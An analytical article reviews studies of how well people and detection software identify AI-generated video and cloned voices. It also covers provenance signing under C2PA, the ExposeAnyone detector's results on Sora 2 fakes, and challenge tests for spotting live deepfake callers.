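The students in Shykula and colleagues' study did better than the paper's phrase "barely above chance" suggests. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake, but only 24% of the real clips. Someone who could see no difference would call both fake equally often, so the students were clearly noticing something in many of the fakes. Averaging their accuracy on fakes and real clips gives about 64%, close to the result of Xue and colleagues.

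The average also hides large differences between generators. Students caught about 76% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made by animating a still picture. They called real clips fake almost exactly as often, so they could not tell the LTX clips from real ones. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, by contrast, participants caught 79% of the fakes that started from a still picture and only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from text alone, though each figure rests on just six clips. Viewers usually don't know which program made a video, so it is hard for them to predict how much looking carefully will help.

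Newer fakes were harder to spot overall. The same students caught 74.5% of the fakes in Celeb-DF++, the collection Lyu helped create. But it also includes face swaps from the older Celeb-DF set, and students caught only 47.6% of those in 84 attempts; good face swaps were fooling people long before text-to-video programs became popular.

*Real or Synthetic?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: 36 observers reliably picked out AI-generated clips. But they compared two clips at a time, which is easier than judging one, and people scrolling through a feed rarely have a genuine version beside the fake. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues had an average sensitivity, *d*′, of 0.66, a measure of how well viewers can tell real clips from fake ones. In the standard model of such tasks, an unbiased viewer with that sensitivity gets about 63% of single clips right (Φ(*d*′/2)) and about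 68% of pairs (Φ(*d*′/√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For voices, Sarfraz and colleagues cite work by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. This measures whether a clone sounds like its target, which is slightly different from whether listeners can tell that a recording is synthetic. The result still supports the FTC's advice not to trust a familiar voice on the phone.

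People also misjudge how well they can spot deepfakes. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the weakest quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants who rated their own AI literacy highly performed better, which gives some support to Lyu's emphasis on it, but they also overrated their performance by more. Those who were too sure of their answers were more willing to share videos they believed were real. The study can't show that overconfidence caused this, and it measured only what people said they would share.

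None of these experiments tests Lyu's main advice, because the viewers could not look up who had posted a clip or whether anyone else had reported the event. Chen and Goh come nearest, since they asked people which cues they had used, including prior knowledge. People who combined what they saw, heard and knew showed no clear difference in how many fakes they caught. They scored better on real videos, though comparisons between individual groups were not statistically significant. Prior knowledge may therefore help people accept genuine footage more than it helps them catch fakes.

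### The cost of doubting everything

Lyu's advice to remember that anything could be AI-generated may lead people to stop believing real videos. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, an MIT Media Lab study, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested a similar effect with 100 people. One group first watched videos clearly labeled as AI-generated, while the other watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the later ones and less confidence in their own judgments.

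The experiment tested exposure to AI videos rather than a warning like Lyu's, and more doubt is not always a mistake when fakes are common. Still, honest labeling did not prevent the effect. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people in every group thought their video had been digitally altered, even in the group that watched an unaltered one.

The harm depends heavily on what share of the clips are fake. If a feed had 1,000 clips and 50 were fake, a viewer who did as well as the students did on the new fakes in DF26 would catch about 26 fakes and wrongly doubt 228 genuine clips. Roughly nine out of ten of the viewer's suspicions would be mistaken. Viewers would probably become less suspicious in a feed with so few fakes, but they would then miss more of them.

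When a viewer suspects that a video is AI-generated, Lyu's source checks can also show that it is real. Michigan Public (2025) gives two examples, an immigration raid in Chicago's Logan Square and a moose eating popcorn. News outlets had reported both events when they happened, and a reverse image search can find such reports or other videos of the same scene. The account's history helps too, since years of ordinary posts about a city are much harder to fake than one clip.

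The checks work less well when only one person filmed an event, or when every other copy traces back to the same post. Aruna Sankaranarayanan, a researcher at MIT, told Mashable that she worried most about fakes of important but less familiar people, because few viewers know what those people look or sound like, which makes the fakes hard to disprove. In such cases, it may be that nobody knows yet whether the clip is real, and a viewer can wait before sharing it.

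People also can't investigate every video they see. Lyu hoped that awareness would "trigger a whole sequence of action," but a person who feels sure that a clip is real has little reason to start checking it. It makes more sense to choose which videos to check by what is at stake. A video that asks for money, accuses someone of a crime or might change a vote deserves a check even if it looks normal, while checking a clip of a moose eating popcorn is usually less urgent.

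## December 2025 to 2026: From looking closely to checking identity and origin

In November 2025 Lyu was still telling readers which flaws to look for in animal videos. His article *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, which The Conversation published on 26 December, gives no signs to look for. In it he describes how much fakes had improved during the year, predicts live impersonation in 2026, and concludes that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate."

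### Why the older cues disappeared

Lyu began with video generators designed to keep a clip consistent from frame to frame. They separate information about a person's identity from information about their motion, so either can be changed without changing the other. He wrote that the resulting faces no longer flicker or warp around the eyes and jawline, flaws that had once been reliable evidence of a fake.

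The face swaps of 2018 also separated expression from identity, but they worked one frame at a time, so small differences between frames showed up as flicker. A newer model, roughly, keeps one description of the person for the whole clip, so the nose in the last frame matches the nose in the first. If it generates the whole picture, it also doesn't need to stretch a small face over a real head. The model can learn blinking, as part of motion, from videos of other people, so it matters much less that photos of the target rarely show closed eyes.

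Lyu wrote that a few seconds of audio were now enough to make a voice clone with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing. In March he had told HuffPost that AI voices lacked the sound of breathing. He now said that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold," and that some major retailers were receiving more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day.

The last change was that more people could make fakes. With tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, a person could describe an idea, have a chatbot write the script and get a polished video within minutes. Lyu added that AI agents could automate the whole process.

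Lyu concluded that synthetic media had become "indistinguishable from authentic recordings for ordinary people." That was too strong for video in general, since viewers in the experiment by Xue and colleagues that November still recognized more than half of the fakes. His narrower claim, about low-resolution video calls and clips on social media, is more plausible because blur and compression hide small flaws. A shorter version from spring 2026, the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous*, omits the sentence about ordinary people but keeps the claim about voices.

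Lyu expected the next fakes to respond live. Instead of playing a fixed video, a scammer could use software to generate an entire participant in a call, with a face, voice and mannerisms that adapted instantly. The fake would also consistently behave like the person it imitated. He wrote that the "meaningful line of defense" would therefore shift away from human judgment, toward signed records of where media came from and software that looks for signs of AI.

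### The figure of 8 million deepfakes

To show how fast deepfakes were spreading, Lyu cited an estimate that their number had risen from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%." The growth rate doesn't match the totals. A sixteenfold rise over two years averages 300% growth a year, while 900% a year would have turned 500,000 into 50 million.

Lyu credited the estimate to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity company, but DeepStrike had only repeated it. In *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a DeepStrike page updated in November 2026, Khalil (2025) now names the UK government as the source and rejects the 900% rate.

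Both figures in the comparison appear to be forecasts rather than counts. The 2023 figure matches a forecast that Ulmer and Tong (2023) reported in *Deepfaking it* in May of that year. The forecast came from DeepMedia, a company that makes detection tools, and covered only video and voice deepfakes on social media. The 8 million was also a projection, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a case study from a UK government unit. By February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* described it as the number "estimated to have been shared." A sixteenfold rise is exactly four doublings, so the projection may assume that the number doubles every six months.

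The 900% may come from an older claim about a different period. In the World Economic Forum article *How to tell reality from a deepfake?*, Letzing (2021) gave "about 900%" as the estimated annual growth in deepfake videos online. Lyu repeated the mismatched figures in the spring 2026 version. The error doesn't weaken his argument much, since fourfold growth is also fast and the number of fakes doesn't determine how hard each one is to recognize.

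### What a signed record can and cannot show

The records Lyu recommended follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose backers include Microsoft, Adobe and Sony. The record travels with the file, and making and checking it works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down facts about the file, such as when a device recorded it, what edits someone made or whether AI produced it.
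2. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing the picture changes the code.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. An editing program that supports the standard can later add its own signed entry.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

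If someone alters the picture after signing, the hashes no longer match, and if someone alters the record, the signature check fails. A forger can sign a fake with a homemade certificate, but the viewer's software should then show the issuer as unrecognized.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. A camera will sign footage of a staged scene. It will also sign footage of a deepfake playing on a good screen, unless it can detect that it is filming a screen.

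A missing record is even harder to interpret, because many genuine files never had one and, as Khalil points out, anyone can strip the record from a file. Suppose half of the clips a viewer sees are fake, no fakes carry a valid camera record, and 5% of genuine clips do. A clip without a record then has about a 51% chance of being fake, barely above the 50% chance before the check. If 95% of genuine clips carried a record, the chance would be about 95%. For now, signed records are much more useful for helping photographers prove that their pictures are genuine than for identifying fakes.

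Generators can also sign their output as AI-made. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Khalil says applies from 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide certain AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it. A forger can still remove the mark or use a program whose maker ignores the rule.

Live calls, the main subject of Lyu's forecast, are harder to sign because there is no finished file. In *Business execs are facing a new threat* (Kahn, 2022), Farid said that C2PA should extend its standard to live video, but that he did not "see immediately how to do it."

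### Detectors and Sora 2

Lyu's other proposed defense was detection software. The only tool he named was his own laboratory's DeepFake-o-meter, and he told readers about the connection. In the spring version, he also called it "currently the only open-source free platform for ordinary users." The site is free, but his laboratory still benefits from the attention. Users also still have to use their own judgment to interpret its scores, which often conflict.

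Detectors in general do worse on fakes from new generators. Khalil cites Deepfake-Eval-2024, in which researchers ran open-source detectors on fakes that were circulating at the time. AUC fell by about 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with the detectors' original test results. A video detector that started near 100% would have ended up close to guessing. Commercial detectors and ones retrained on newer material did better. WITNESS, a human rights group that runs a rapid response service for suspected deepfakes, described the same problem in its 2025 cases in Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025).

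A more promising method, *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026), came from researchers at the University of Tokyo and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany. It looks for a mismatch between a face and the way it moves. If a generator borrows or invents the motion, a fake may have the right face but the wrong mannerisms. Farid's Zelenskyy detector relied on a similar idea.

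The researchers trained a model on 445 hours of ordinary video to predict facial expressions from speech. The model represents the expression in each frame with 53 numbers, three of them for the jaw. The researchers then used genuine videos of one person to train a small add-on specific to that person. With eight videos, this takes less than 15 minutes.

To check a suspicious clip, the software extracts the expressions and adds random noise to them. The model then uses the soundtrack to predict that noise, once with the person's add-on and once without it. The score is the error with the add-on divided by the error without it. If the clip is genuine, information about the person's habits should improve the prediction and lower the score. The division adjusts for the fact that some speech is harder to predict, whoever is talking.

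Shiohara and colleagues tested this on Sora 2 fakes of the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. For each person they used 12 genuine clips, 12 fakes and 40 other genuine videos for reference. The table gives AUC in percent for their method and four of the ten older detectors they tried.

| Detector | iJustine | Cuban | Altman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
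| AltFreezing | 27.8 | 38.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 |
| LipForensics | 48.6 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 46.3 |
| EFFORT | 85.4 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| B-Free | 66.0 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 71.3 |
| ExposeAnyone | 98.6 | 84.7 | 100.0 | 94.4 |

The ten older detectors averaged about 54%, close to chance. AltFreezing did much worse because it usually scored the fakes as less suspicious than the genuine clips.

Press coverage made the new result sound stronger than it was. Liu (2026), in *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%* ("Facial movement analysis identifies deepfakes with over 95% accuracy"), reported that the method had correctly identified nearly 95% of the Sora 2 fakes. But the 94.4% figure is the AUC, not the share of fakes the method caught. That share depends on where the user sets the cutoff, and a lower cutoff catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. The result is encouraging but preliminary because the test used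 36 fakes of three people.

The method worked well on heavily compressed video, which many earlier detectors could not handle. On another collection of fakes, severe compression lowered its AUC by 2 points and AltFreezing's by almost 37. But it needs a soundtrack and genuine videos of the person, so it suits politicians better than strangers and cannot check footage of an event such as a plane crash. It is also too slow for a live call, since scoring an eight-second clip takes 25 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, not counting the time to extract the expressions. If generators become as good at copying mannerisms as Lyu expects, the mismatch it relies on will shrink.

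### Common sense and visible flaws

Two weeks after writing that the defense would move away from human judgment, Lyu seemed to say the opposite. He told NBC News that "common awareness and common sense" are the most important protections people have and require no special training. His remarks appear in the University at Buffalo's *AI is intensifying a 'collapse' of trust online, experts say* (2026).

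Judging a picture is different from judging its source, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Lyu told NBC that a photo or video may itself be fine, but somebody untrustworthy may have posted it or put it in the wrong context. Better generators don't make it harder to ask who posted a clip or whether anyone else reported the event. The December article would have been clearer if Lyu had kept this distinction throughout. Its last line is about pixels, but "human judgment" also covers the source checks he had been recommending since 2024.

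That January, he told Politico that inconsistent visuals, unnatural movements and details that don't match real-world evidence can give away fake plane-crash footage, according to the University at Buffalo's *Prof. Siwei Lyu on the Rise of AI-Generated Disaster Misinformation*. Comparing a clip with the evidence, such as the aircraft type in official reports, is a source check, but looking for unnatural movement is the kind of inspection he had just called inadequate. In April, he was still pointing out a malformed hand in a fake photo.

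This isn't a flat contradiction, since the December article was partly a forecast and people will keep making careless fakes with older tools. Flaws can still expose those fakes, though a lack of flaws doesn't prove that something is real.

### Asking a caller to cover their face

In February 2026 Lyu still offered a visual test for live calls. WPTV's *As AI improves, real-time deepfakes pose growing risks*, a Scripps News report, quotes him suggesting that people ask a caller to put a hand partly in front of their face. He expected the technology to overcome such tricks, but said it had not yet reached the point where "we truly have no way to tell."

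Tests like this go back to at least 2022, when free programs could already swap faces during a call and the FBI was warning about deepfakes in remote job interviews. That August, the company Metaphysic used one such program, DeepFaceLive, to make a volunteer look like various celebrities. The Next Web's *Want to spot a deepfake video caller?* (2022) reports that most of the fakes looked good from the front but stopped being convincing when the volunteer turned a full 90 degrees.

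When a person turns sideways, about half of the landmarks that a face swap uses to position the new face are out of sight, and the software may place the hidden eye on unrelated pixels. The generator was also trained on few pictures of the target in profile, since people rarely pose that way.

A hand in front of the face causes a different problem, because the software has to separate the hand's pixels from the face's in every frame. If it gets this wrong, it may draw the face over the fingers or distort both. A forger can retouch or remove those frames in a recorded video, but not during a live call.

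Yisroel Mirsky, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tried many such challenges. Kahn reports that Mirsky asked callers to pass an object across the face, stroke their hair or lift and fold their shirt. For voice calls, he suggested whistling, humming a random tune or trying an unusual accent. Mirsky reasoned that a generator needs thousands of examples of an action to imitate it well, so a forger cannot prepare for every request. Software that has learned to render a pencil may still fail with a mug. A random request is therefore better than always asking to see a hand, which a forger can now expect.

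Even in 2022, one YouTuber had gotten around the side-view test with a convincing profile of Jerry Seinfeld in a scene from *Pulp Fiction*, though it took extensive editing and the original actor already looked like Seinfeld from the side. The Next Web noted that future programs might replace the whole head. Lyu predicted software that would generate the entire caller. Such software would draw the hand and face together, leaving no pasted face for the hand to disrupt.

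A caller who passes the test may therefore still be using deepfake software that can handle that request. Failing it doesn't prove the caller is fake, because background blurring or a poor connection can smear a real hand. For important calls, Farid suggested to Kahn a variant of calling back, in which you text a number known to be the person's and ask whether they are on the call. This can fail if the scammer also controls the phone.

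### Farid's doubts

By mid-2026 Hany Farid sounded more pessimistic than Lyu. In June, PYMNTS reported on his self-doubt in *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). In July, he said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that he no longer trusted his eyes and that fakes were evading tools he had built.

Lyu's December article was about ordinary viewers, whereas Farid has spent decades examining images professionally. Farid's doubts are one person's account rather than a measurement, but they suggest that training won't restore ordinary viewers' lost ability to spot fakes. His remark about the tools is more of a problem for Lyu, who wanted software to take over part of the detection.

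In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. "Fake" may cover more than deepfakes here, and the share will differ greatly between feeds. But if half of the clips in a feed were deepfakes, viewers as accurate as the students in the DF26 experiment would be right about 69% of the time when they suspected one, far more often than in a feed with few deepfakes.
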